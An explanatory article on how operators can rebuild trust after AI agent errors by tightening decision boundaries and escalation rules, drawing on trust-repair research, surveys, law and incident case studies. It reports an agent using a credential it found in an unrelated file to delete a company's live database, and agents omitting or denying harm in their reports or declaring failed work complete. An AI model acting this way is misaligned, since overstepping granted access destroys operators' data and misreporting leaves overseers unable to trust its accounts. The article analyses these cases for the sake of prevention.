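# Rebuilding trust after an AI system error by changing escalation rules and decision boundaries

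## What an error does to trust, and what an operator can change

Trust repair is the effort to restore people's willingness to rely on someone or something that has let them down. Management researchers have studied it since the 1990s, mostly between individuals and between companies and their employees or customers. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as making payments or changing bookings, without a person approving each one. When an agent makes a serious error, its operator (the organisation that runs it) can apologise, compensate the people harmed or replace the system. The operator often also limits what the agent may decide alone and passes more cases to a person.

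An operator that chooses this last option rewrites the agent's decision boundaries and escalation rules. A decision boundary here is a written limit on what the system may decide or do without a person. In machine learning, the term also means the line a classifier draws between two classes. An escalation rule specifies when the system must stop and pass a decision on, who receives it, and what happens if nobody answers.

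In a hypothetical case, a shop lets an AI agent pay refunds of up to $500 without human approval. One weekend the agent pays 60 false claims, all made with the same forged receipt. The shop then lowers the limit to $100 and sends larger claims to a person. The stakeholders are all those who depend on the system or answer for it, including customers waiting for legitimate refunds, the staff who now handle the larger claims, the owners who bore the loss, and perhaps a regulator. It is not obvious whether they should trust the agent more after the change than before it.

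### Trust and what earns it

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can watch or control them. Vulnerability is central to this definition. An owner who approves every payment has much less to lose than one who lets the agent pay from the shop's account, and may work happily with the agent without trusting it at all. Trust is also separate from relying on someone. In the model, people weigh their trust against the perceived risk and go ahead only when the trust is greater, so the same owner might let the agent handle a $20 claim alone but hesitate over a $500 one.

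The definition fits machines a little awkwardly. Mayer and colleagues wrote it for parties that others see as acting with a will of their own. In their counter-example, a farmer takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. An AI agent falls somewhere between a colleague and the weather. Automation researchers still speak of trust in systems, which is fine as long as "trust" means only a willingness to be vulnerable to what the system will do.

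Trustworthiness, as distinct from trust, is the set of qualities that make trust deserved. Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of candidates to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. Each can be high while the others are low. Because ability in one task often doesn't carry over to another, they insisted that the question "Do you trust them?" must also specify "trust them to do what?" An agent's good record of answering delivery questions is not evidence that it can spot forged receipts. After a bad outcome, people revise their view of whichever quality they think failed.

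Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, and people can trust a system too little or too much. *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (2023) draws on earlier experiments in which even mild errors by an automated aid pushed people into extreme under-trust. Explaining the error, the usual remedy, can raise trust too far. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) recounts work by Dzindolet and colleagues, who found that people who saw an automated system err came to distrust it unless they were told why it might err, and that the explanation raised their trust and reliance even where the system did not deserve it. A rise in trust after an operator's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the repair went well. Someone has to compare that trust with the system's record on decisions that a person has since checked for correctness.

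### Incompetence and dishonesty

A breach of trust is a competence violation if people blame it on lack of skill or reliability, and an integrity violation if they blame it on dishonesty or broken principles. The shop's lost weekend looks like a competence violation. If a manager had spotted the forged receipt on the Saturday and hidden the losses from the owners, it would also look like an integrity violation. The same act can be labeled either way, depending on what people believe happened.

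*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment built on that ambiguity. 200 students watched a filmed job interview with an accountant whose former employer accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's gains. The accusation was either that she did not know the tax rules or that she misfiled on purpose. She responded either by taking responsibility, apologising and promising it would not happen again, or by denying the charge and blaming office politics. The students, playing the hiring manager, rated her on seven-point scales. A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accountancy board that either cleared her or confirmed her guilt.

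| Accusation | Her response | Perceived integrity, no ruling | Willingness to hire, no ruling | Perceived integrity, guilty ruling | Willingness to hire, guilty ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Misfiled on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Misfiled on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

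With no ruling, apology worked better for the competence violation and denial for the integrity violation, though two of the five measures in that first experiment did not show the pattern. Kim and colleagues explain it by how people read evidence about character. People treat one good performance as strong evidence of skill, since an incompetent person could not have managed it, while one bad performance might just be an off day. But because dishonest people behave honestly much of the time, an honest act is weak evidence of honesty, whereas people take a single embezzlement as proof of dishonesty. Someone who apologizes for a blunder therefore admits a forgivable fault and promises improvement, while someone who apologizes for cheating confirms the dishonesty that people find hardest to set aside.

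In a pilot with 71 other students, willingness to hire fell from 5.28 to 3.26 after the competence accusation and from 4.84 to 2.00 after the integrity accusation. An apology or denial restored much of the lost trust, but scores generally stayed below the starting level.

The cases where the applicant was ruled guilty are evidence against advising an operator to deny a shameful accusation. When she had simply not known the rules but denied it, her perceived integrity ended at 2.62, level with that of the applicant who had cheated and admitted it, because she had now lied as well. When she had misfiled deliberately, a false denial made people much less willing to hire her (2.82, against 4.07 if she admitted it) but barely changed her perceived integrity, which was already very low. Kim and colleagues were concerned that, on most of their measures, people who lied about an integrity violation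 were judged little more harshly for the lie.

Stronger evidence for denial comes from *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017), in which 282 students read newspaper stories about a fictitious energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. Even when the story described hidden-camera footage of an official taking the money, denial did better than apology on perceived integrity and benevolence, and equally well on ability and willingness to trust. But the study measured reactions immediately after the reading, and no investigation in the stories established whether the company was guilty. Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, tested what happens when a denial proves false. When an organisation denied responsibility for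 management misconduct and then turned out to be responsible, its reputation suffered and people grew angrier. Taking positive action left it with a better reputation than denial or silence did.

Denial therefore works only if the facts stay uncertain, which is unlikely for an operator of an AI agent because the agent's actions leave records. The shop's accounts, for example, contain sixty payment entries, each with the same receipt attached.

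### What people think caused it

Besides judging skill or honesty, people form a view of what caused the error. Tomlinson and Mayer (2009), in *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, argued that three features of the perceived cause explain when trustworthiness needs repair and how the party at fault can repair it. These are locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside that party), controllability (whether the party could have done something about it) and stability (whether the cause will persist).

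The shop's stakeholders could explain what happened that weekend in three ways. They might think the forger was unusually good, in which case the cause lies outside the shop and the shop has little to repair. They might blame the shop for not giving the agent a way to notice a receipt it had already seen, which the shop can fix with a rule. Or they might think AI systems simply cannot judge documents. A customer who believes this will see the problem as permanent and think rules can only contain it.

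The shop's $100 limit reduces the most that any single false claim can cost, but it doesn't address the cause, so sixty forged claims for $90 each would still go through. A rule sending every reused receipt to a person would address the cause. An operator that identifies the cause can tell people whether its change addresses it or only limits losses. If the operator announces a lower limit without a diagnosis, people have to guess.

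Some of this carries over to machines. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which errors caused by a self-driving car damaged trust more than errors caused by other drivers or the road, which is an effect of locus. The findings on stability are more mixed. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) starts from the repeated finding that people judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a human. One suggested reason is that people believe algorithms cannot learn and so will repeat their mistakes. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) found that trust rises when people see the error as something the algorithm can learn from. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five studies, with 1,167 participants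 and real incentives, in which people made more use of algorithms labelled as "learning".

In *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, Sun and Cryder (2020) had 302 participants read about a human or an algorithm that erred and then made corrections. People kept trusting the algorithm but lost confidence in the human, which is evidence against the idea that people dismiss machines as impossible to correct. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the result fits the others if people take a visible correction as a sign that the cause of the error is gone.

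Opinions about language models look similarly unsettled. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a paper on chatbot apologies, sorted users' reactions to different kinds of error. For hallucinations (confident statements that are false), about 14% expressed a belief that the AI could improve, about 18% expressed a loss of trust, and 20% said their trust depended on what the AI did next. A well-aimed change has the best chance of persuading that last group. Early experiments also suggest that such changes can help. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais, 2021) found support for a sequence in which voluntary repair, including structural change, makes the cause seem less likely to recur and so raises trust.

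There is a catch for the shop. Its agent has learned nothing. The people who run it have.

### The agent and the organisation behind it

Trust in the system and trust in its operator are separate attitudes, and a single error can damage both. Trust in the agent depends mostly on ability, meaning how well it tells true claims from false ones. Benevolence and integrity belong more naturally to the shop, which chose the agent, set the $500 limit and decides what to disclose. *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (Gillespie and Dietz, 2009) applies the three qualities to whole organisations. Ability becomes collective competence, benevolence becomes care for stakeholders' well-being, and integrity becomes consistent adherence to acceptable moral principles. The paper also argues that serious failures have several internal causes even when one actor seems to blame. Its example is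 Nick Leeson, the trader whose losses destroyed Barings Bank. His trades went ahead because management and controls were inadequate. The argument applies equally when the actor is an AI agent. Because the organisation is by definition partly responsible for such a failure, Gillespie and Dietz did not regard denial as a credible response.

Damage to one quality can also lower trust in another. In the pilot by Kim and colleagues, an accusation of ignorance alone also lowered perceived integrity, from 5.32 to 3.51, although the film stopped before the applicant could reply and viewers may have expected worse to follow. Repair seems to spread less. Gillespie and Dietz doubted that good news about one quality would restore the others, and *Denial and Empathy* (2019), citing Tomlinson and Mayer, likewise ties repair to the specific quality that was damaged. A frank apology from the shop may restore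 its reputation for honesty without improving anyone's opinion of the agent.

Sending every refund claim above $100 to a person does not change how well the agent spots forged receipts, so calibrated trust in its judgement of receipts should stay as it was after the error. The refund process as a whole may deserve more trust, because a person now sees those claims.

### Where the agent's authority ends

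A decision boundary and an escalation rule are each incomplete without the other. Suppose a claim for $240 arrives on a Sunday night, and the boundary bars the agent from paying it. Without an escalation rule, the claim might sit in a queue, or the agent might turn the customer down. With an escalation rule, the claim goes to a particular member of staff. If that person has not answered by a set time, it moves to someone else or stays unpaid with a notice to the customer.

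An escalation rule can also apply inside the boundary. For example, the agent may have to escalate a $40 claim because the receipt has been submitted before. But a rule that triggers only when the agent doubts a claim is a poor substitute for a boundary such as a dollar limit, which doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. The agent paid all 60 false claims, so a rule that relied on its doubts might never have triggered.

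In research on trust repair, new limits and rules count as substantive responses because they change something, unlike verbal responses such as apologies, explanations, denials and promises. Gillespie and Dietz list revised decision-making authority among the steps that constrain untrustworthy behaviour. They argue that an organisation also needs steps that demonstrate trustworthiness, such as accepting responsibility and making reparations, because removing a reason for distrust does not by itself give people a reason to trust.

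Mayer and colleagues had noted a related problem, that under a strong control system people may attribute good conduct to the controls and learn little about whoever is behaving well. The shop's owners could go a month without a false refund under the $100 limit and still not know how the agent would handle a $400 claim.

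## What customers, staff, regulators and the public ask to see

The shop's new $100 limit takes effect immediately, but most of the people it should reassure will never see it. A customer with a genuine claim wants her refund and someone to call about it. The clerks who now review the larger claims want to know why they were given the work, and the owners want to know whether the error could happen again.

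Most evidence about what people want to see after an AI error comes from surveys, which record stated preferences. Someone who tells a pollster that one costly mistake would put them off an AI agent might keep using it after a real mistake because it saves time. Legal disclosure requirements for operators are more definite, but they cover far fewer errors.

### Customers

Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* surveyed 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan about what they would do after a costly mistake by an AI agent, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Of these, 55% said they would keep the agent but limit it to non-financial tasks, 31% would keep using it for everything and treat the mistake as user error, and 14% would stop using it.

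The most popular answer was to narrow what the agent may do, which is also what operators tend to do. But the agent in that question works for the consumer, who can set its limits, whereas the shop's agent works for the shop and makes decisions about the customer's money. The three answers also add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say that they would carry on if the company changed the agent's rules. The survey therefore can't show whether a new limit set by the operator would have satisfied the 55%.

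Among respondents, 71% rated a human-only escalation channel as important, and 77% wanted human approval before an agent acts. A human-only channel lets the customer reach a person, whereas an escalation rule tells the agent when to refer a case to one. A shop can easily have one without the other. For example, its agent might pass a $240 claim to a clerk while the customer has nobody to call.

Consumers disagree about who should be responsible for an AI agent's mistakes. When Blackbox asked about a financial error, 38% said all parties should share the responsibility, 28% chose the company that built the AI, 20% the user and 14% the platform where the transaction happened. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports a clearer expectation that the AI platform will take responsibility. It also reports that consumers want spending limits, purchase approval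 and an explanation of what the agent did and why. An operator that names a responsible person at least gives customers someone to contact first.

Blackbox's respondents also said that guarantees and insurance against losses would raise their confidence, as would security checks, stronger regulation and the power to limit the agent or switch it off. A "Verified AI Agent" feature appealed to 78% of them, but Sumsub, which commissioned the survey, sells identity verification and so has a commercial interest in that result.

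### Staff and business buyers

There is less survey evidence on staff. SalesTechStar's *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight* covers a January 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at work. In the survey, 17% said AI could run on its own with minimal human involvement, 35% thought it was reliable with light review, and another 35% thought it was reliable with dedicated human oversight. 64% expected the need for human review to grow. Connext Global, the outsourcing firm behind the survey, has an interest in showing a need for human review. The figures also don't show how many of these workers would want to do the reviewing.

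Gillespie and Dietz, whose theory of trust repair is about employees, put more weight on the account of what happened. Staff often know enough to compare the official version with what they saw, and some will expose a false one. If managers don't share the findings, staff won't know the reason for the new rules and probably won't commit to them. A clerk at the shop told only to check claims above $100 might check the amount and the customer's name, then approve the same forged receipt for the 61st time.

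Companies that buy or build agents want records. *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reported a panel discussion among executives. Dev Rishi of the security company Rubrik, who had met executives from 180 companies, said that trust in agents required clear procedures for when something went wrong and systems that showed they were operating within policy. Chandhu Nair of the retailer Lowe's wanted to know each agent's identity, who was accountable for it, how consistent its output was, and what trail it left to explain when and why a mistake occurred. Kathleen Peters of the credit-data company Experian asked what a business could fall back on. These are conference remarks, and Rubrik has products to sell, but the executives went further than the consumer surveys in asking for evidence that a limit holds.

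### The public

The largest survey of what would reassure people is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Respondents rated statements beginning "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…", and the percentages below include those who only "somewhat" agreed.

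| Safeguard | Agree |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Accuracy and reliability are monitored | 84% |
| Organisations train employees in safe and responsible use | 84% |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge the output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system adheres to international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
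| An independent third party assures the system | 74% |

Seven of the eight answers fall within four points of each other. Respondents could agree with every safeguard without giving anything up, so the table is a poor guide to which one an operator should offer first. It shows very broad approval for human intervention and clear accountability. None of the statements described an agent with a narrower remit or an operator that had changed its rules after an error.

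Demand for safeguards seems to be growing. In the 17 countries that the researchers surveyed twice, the share of people who would be more willing to trust AI if such assurances were in place rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

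The most common response to an error is a public statement. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from a public repository of harms involving AI and automation. The party responsible made a public statement in 51% of them, a count that includes denials and justifications. Someone investigated in 34%. Design changes followed in 11%, changes to law or policy in 7%, and compensation in 6%.

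Those figures probably understate how often companies change their rules, because the repository relies largely on news reports, which miss changes that companies make quietly. A language model also did most of the coding, and it matched human coders on 87% of the action labels. Changes that outsiders can't find out about do little for their trust, however. Synthesia, which makes AI video software, made its new limits visible. After a defamatory incident, it restricted content creation to verified business users and banned topics such as politics and race.

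### What the law requires

Few laws require an operator to show anyone its new rules. As of December 2026, the main duties in the European Union and the United States differ mostly in who receives the information.

| Law or code | Who must hear about the error | Who must see the changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for "high-risk" systems | National market surveillance authority | The authority and businesses using the system, under duties that do not yet apply |
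| EU code for general-purpose AI models (voluntary) | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53, for frontier AI developers | State Office of Emergency Services | The public, if a large developer materially changes its safety framework |
| US crash reporting order, for automated driving | NHTSA, the federal road safety agency | Nobody, unless the company issues a recall |

None of these would apply to the shop. The EU's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and a refund agent is unlikely to qualify.

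For systems that qualify, the AI Act puts the reporting duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, and may well have written its escalation rules, is the "deployer". *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of either party becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

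Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A provider in a hurry to fix the system could break this rule, though it is unclear whether an emergency limit would count. A sensible provider would keep a copy of the old rules and logs before changing anything.

Articles 14 and 20 deal more directly with limits and escalation. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. Under Article 20, a provider whose system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform deployers. If the system poses a risk, the provider must also tell the authority what correction it has made.

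Neither article applies yet. The EU published an amending law on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months.

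The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone Article 73, so formally the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define those systems. Most likely, nobody has to report under Article 73 before December 2027, though this is an inference from how the articles fit together.

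The same timetable gives providers a reason to avoid thoroughly redesigning an older system after an error, because doing so could bring it under the Act. A high-risk system already on the market when the obligations start will generally come under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards (systems for public authorities have a separate deadline). It is unclear whether lowering a spending limit would count as a significant change.

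*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists building public trust among the aims of the duty to report incidents under Article 73. But the reports go to national authorities and then to the Commission, and Article 73 does not require anyone to publish them. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 83% of people were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, so unpublished reports to an authority are unlikely to reassure them.

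Makers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a separate, voluntary code. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter*, signatories write a framework for managing severe risks, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office of it. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are two days for critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies can meet the underlying legal duties in other ways, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

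California comes closest to making developers publish a changed rule. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for their most powerful models. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the framework concerns catastrophic risks, so an agent that pays forged claims or cancels the wrong bookings would not normally trigger these requirements.

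In the US, NHTSA's standing order, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving within five days. These reports describe the crash, but changes to a system's driving rules become public mainly through recalls. The manufacturer must then describe the defect and its remedy in a filing that NHTSA publishes.

Public disclosure may not be enough if nobody has to act on it. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a New York City law that requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and publish audit results, but does not require them to fix the problems found. Critics said that employers could comply by publishing superficial results or adding a human reviewer. Sometimes a regulator sets the limit itself, as when the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and ordered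 new oversight measures.

### Where a rule change fits in the repair

Gillespie and Dietz described four stages in which an organisation repairs trust. In the immediate response, leaders acknowledge the failure, express regret, announce an investigation and stop whatever they already know to be dangerous. The organisation then diagnoses the failure, makes reforms and evaluates whether they worked.

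A rule change can belong to either the first stage or the third. An operator that stops after the first stage has only a stopgap, even if it presents the change as a solution. The shop's $100 limit is a first-stage measure, which it could adopt on the Monday morning before anyone understood what had gone wrong. In diagnosing the error, the shop might then find that the agent never compared receipts and that nobody looked at refund totals over the weekend. In the third stage, it would add the rule on reused receipts as a reform, apologize and accept responsibility, and offer to make good any harm. It should also reconsider the $100 limit at that point, because it chose the limit without knowing the cause.

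Gillespie and Dietz expected a rushed diagnosis to damage trust because it may be wrong, and a slow one to do so because people fill the silence with rumours. They suggested interim reports of whatever the organisation can verify. They also argued that the organisation's signals must be consistent. If the shop sends large claims to clerks for careful review but still rewards the clerks for speed, they will notice that it values speed more.

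They regarded the final evaluation as helpful but not essential to restoring trust. That standard may be too lax for an AI agent if the aim is for people to trust it as much as its reliability warrants. Unless the shop checks a sample of decisions, it can't tell whether its new rules catch forged receipts or merely delay honest customers.

*Repairing trust in organizations and institutions* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015) describes six mechanisms for repairing trust, which an organisation can combine. The examples below apply them to the shop.

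| Mechanism | How it should restore trust | What the shop could do | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | People reach a shared account of what happened | Explain how one receipt worked 60 times | An inquiry may uncover something worse or settle on a scapegoat |
| Relational | Apology, penance and compensation ease anger | Apologise for late refunds and compensate those customers | It may be a show |
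| Regulation and formal control | Rules and sanctions prevent a repeat | Set the $100 limit and the reused-receipt rule | Heavy control reduces flexibility and can signal distrust of staff |
| Ethical culture | Shared norms guide people where no rule does | Praise a clerk who reports a suspicious batch | Bad cultures are hard to change |
| Transparency and accountability | Outsiders can inspect decisions and results | Publish refund errors every month | People must trust the operator to include the bad news |
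| Transference | A trusted third party lends its credibility | Bring in an outside auditor | The third party may refuse, or damage its own name |

New decision boundaries and escalation rules are a form of formal control, one of the six mechanisms, but much of what stakeholders ask for falls under the other five. Customers who want compensation are asking for relational repair, and Nair's trail of past mistakes would serve sense-making and transparency. The same rule can also affect groups differently. At Siemens, strict controls after a bribery scandal helped regain outsiders' trust but caused problems with employees.

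Gillespie co-wrote both papers, but they differ on when formal control works best. In 2009, Gillespie and Dietz proposed that constraints would be more effective after an integrity violation than after a competence violation. They relied on an asymmetry that Kim and colleagues had described, in which a show of honesty counts for less than a show of skill. In 2015, Bachmann and colleagues cited earlier research by Sitkin and Roth for nearly the opposite view, that legalistic remedies restore trust only after competence violations. They argued that after an integrity violation, rules also need to be supported by a change of culture.

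If the earlier paper is right, the shop would gain more by showing that its agent can now spot a forged receipt than by announcing a limit. If the later one is right, rules can repair this kind of failure. Neither paper tested the question on an AI agent. People will usually attribute an AI agent's errors to a lack of skill, so the papers disagree about the most common case.

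## Setting limits on what the system may decide alone

Whichever paper is right about rules and competence, a new limit does little good if the same error can get past it, as a forged $90 claim gets past the shop's limit. An operator can write better limits by working backwards from the error: reconstructing what the agent did from the logs, listing every missing check that would have stopped the action, and writing one limit for each.

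In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The case is unusually well documented because both PocketOS and its hosting firm, Railway, published accounts of it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing routine work in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web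 domains. The agent used it to send a single command, which took nine seconds to delete the volume that held the live data.

Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, and Crane announced this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Some later accounts, such as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), still describe the backups as unrecoverable.

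A timeline like this is only part of the reconstruction. In *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask what an insurer would need in order to pay for a loss caused by a company's own AI system. They argue that the company must show both a record of events and the state the system was in: its prompts, retrieved documents, model version, memory, tool calls, credentials and approvals. At PocketOS, the credentials matter most. From the timeline alone, an operator might conclude that the agent needed a rule against deleting volumes, but the token's permissions show that anyone who found it, including a thief, could have done the same damage.

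| What happened | What was missing | A limit that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met a credential error and looked for a way round it | A point at which it had to stop | On a credential error, the agent stops and passes the task to a named engineer |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | A barrier between the agent and other people's credentials | The agent can read only the credentials issued for its task |
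| A token meant for web domains could delete storage | A match between the token's purpose and its powers | The live system refuses any token issued for staging work |
| One command deleted the live volume | A second person, or a delay | Someone outside the agent's session confirms any deletion of live data |
| The backups went with the volume | Separate storage | Backups sit where the agent's credentials don't work |

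A legal commentary on Mondaq listed similar failures and pointed out that the safeguards against them are decades older than AI agents. PocketOS could have set the first two limits itself, but the other three depended at least partly on what Railway offered. In a post written while the data was still missing, Crane made five demands of vendors but announced no new limits for PocketOS's own agent.

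Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, described several narrower kinds of token and said that this one had the broadest access available, to everything in the account. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating tokens had not made the right choice obvious, and promised to review it.

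Both have a point. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes project tokens that work in only one environment, so a staging token should have failed on the live volume. Within that environment, however, project tokens could create, update and delete volumes, though not rename them, as a customer, 0xsikipon, noted in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* in September 2026. PocketOS could have confined its token to staging, but apparently could not have limited an ordinary token to managing domains.

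Crane asked that deletions require a confirmation step an agent could not complete by itself. Railway added a delay instead. Its dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), published on 1 May, that it had extended the 48-hour window to the API because of the incident.

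Delaying a deletion protects the data but doesn't keep the service running. In a later support thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway's support bot explained that a deleted volume is effectively frozen during the 48 hours, so PocketOS's customers would still have lost access until someone restored it. Someone also has to notice the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes final at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

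The backups are the least settled part. Railway now delays their deletion too, and Abdelwahab said the company also keeps offsite copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. Crane had asked for backups on a separate volume from the data they protect, but Abdelwahab did not announce that change in the statement.

Railway had some warning. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API command and lost live data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). In reply, a Railway employee confirmed that the API bypassed the 48-hour window. The customer wrote that they had deleted the volume themselves, so the missing check affected people as well as AI systems.

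Operators can find such gaps before they cause a loss. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes an anonymous company where two coding agents deleted tables from live databases during legitimate work. The tables were temporary and nobody lost anything, so the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. But the agents had acted without approval, on live systems, with the power to destroy data. An operator that analyzed those deletions the same way as the PocketOS error would set much the same limits. The story is a single illustration and does not show how common such near misses are.

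### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent replied, in part, "I violated every principle I was given", and said it had failed to verify, to read Railway's documentation and to ask before acting. Many news outlets called the reply a confession, and Crane treated it as the agent's own testimony.

The agent's confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model wrote it afterwards, when asked about its conduct, and had its rules to quote from. A language model can write a convincing admission from such material whether or not the rules affected its earlier choice. The confession, as Crane quoted it, also does not mention the token or the backups. An operator who relied on it would tell the agent to check more carefully next time and might leave the token where it was.

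Agents often misreport even plain facts about what they did. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline simulations and had current models attempt the same tasks. They used code to check whether harm had occurred, then compared the results with the agents' reports. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. The PocketOS agent did admit the harm, so these figures don't show that its confession was false. But if an agent can be wrong about whether it destroyed something, its explanation of why it did so deserves even less weight.

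In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. It destroyed the files one after another by moving them to a place that did not exist, then declared that stage of the job complete. When the user asked it to undo the damage, it apologised repeatedly but could not find the files. Vanlightly advises keeping recovery outside the agent, in logs, versioned data and backups that it cannot alter.

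A better way to test a suspected cause is to remove it and see whether the error stops. Wang and colleagues built nearly all their simulations in at least two versions, one with the hazard blamed in the original report and one without it. Across five models, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. An operator can do this on a small scale. PocketOS, for example, could have rerun the task several times on dummy data, first with the account-wide token accessible and then with only a staging token.

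The confession could still suggest something to test, because in it the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. If that guess caused the error, a clear label on the live volume should make the error rarer. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the two most common causes they could identify were that the agent failed to see the hazard and that the task itself called for the harmful step. Asking the agent whether it had followed its rules would not have revealed either cause.

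### Where to draw the line

Vanlightly suggests that anyone building an agent ask what damage its tools and permissions could do, whether each action can be undone, and whether something can limit its scope. Operators can use those questions to set limits along five dimensions.

Reversibility is usually the first thing to consider, because an operator can tolerate more errors if it can undo them. It depends partly on design. Railway, for example, made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours without changing the agents that use it. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that the wrong person has already read, and others can be undone only in theory. The shop is entitled to its money back from the forger but is unlikely to get it.

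Losses need two limits, one for each action and one for the total. The shop's $100 limit applies to each action. If the shop also capped the agent's refunds at $1,000 per weekend, the agent would have to stop after eleven $90 claims. On a busy weekend, the cap would also delay refunds to honest customers, so the shop should consider its normal refund total when setting the cap.

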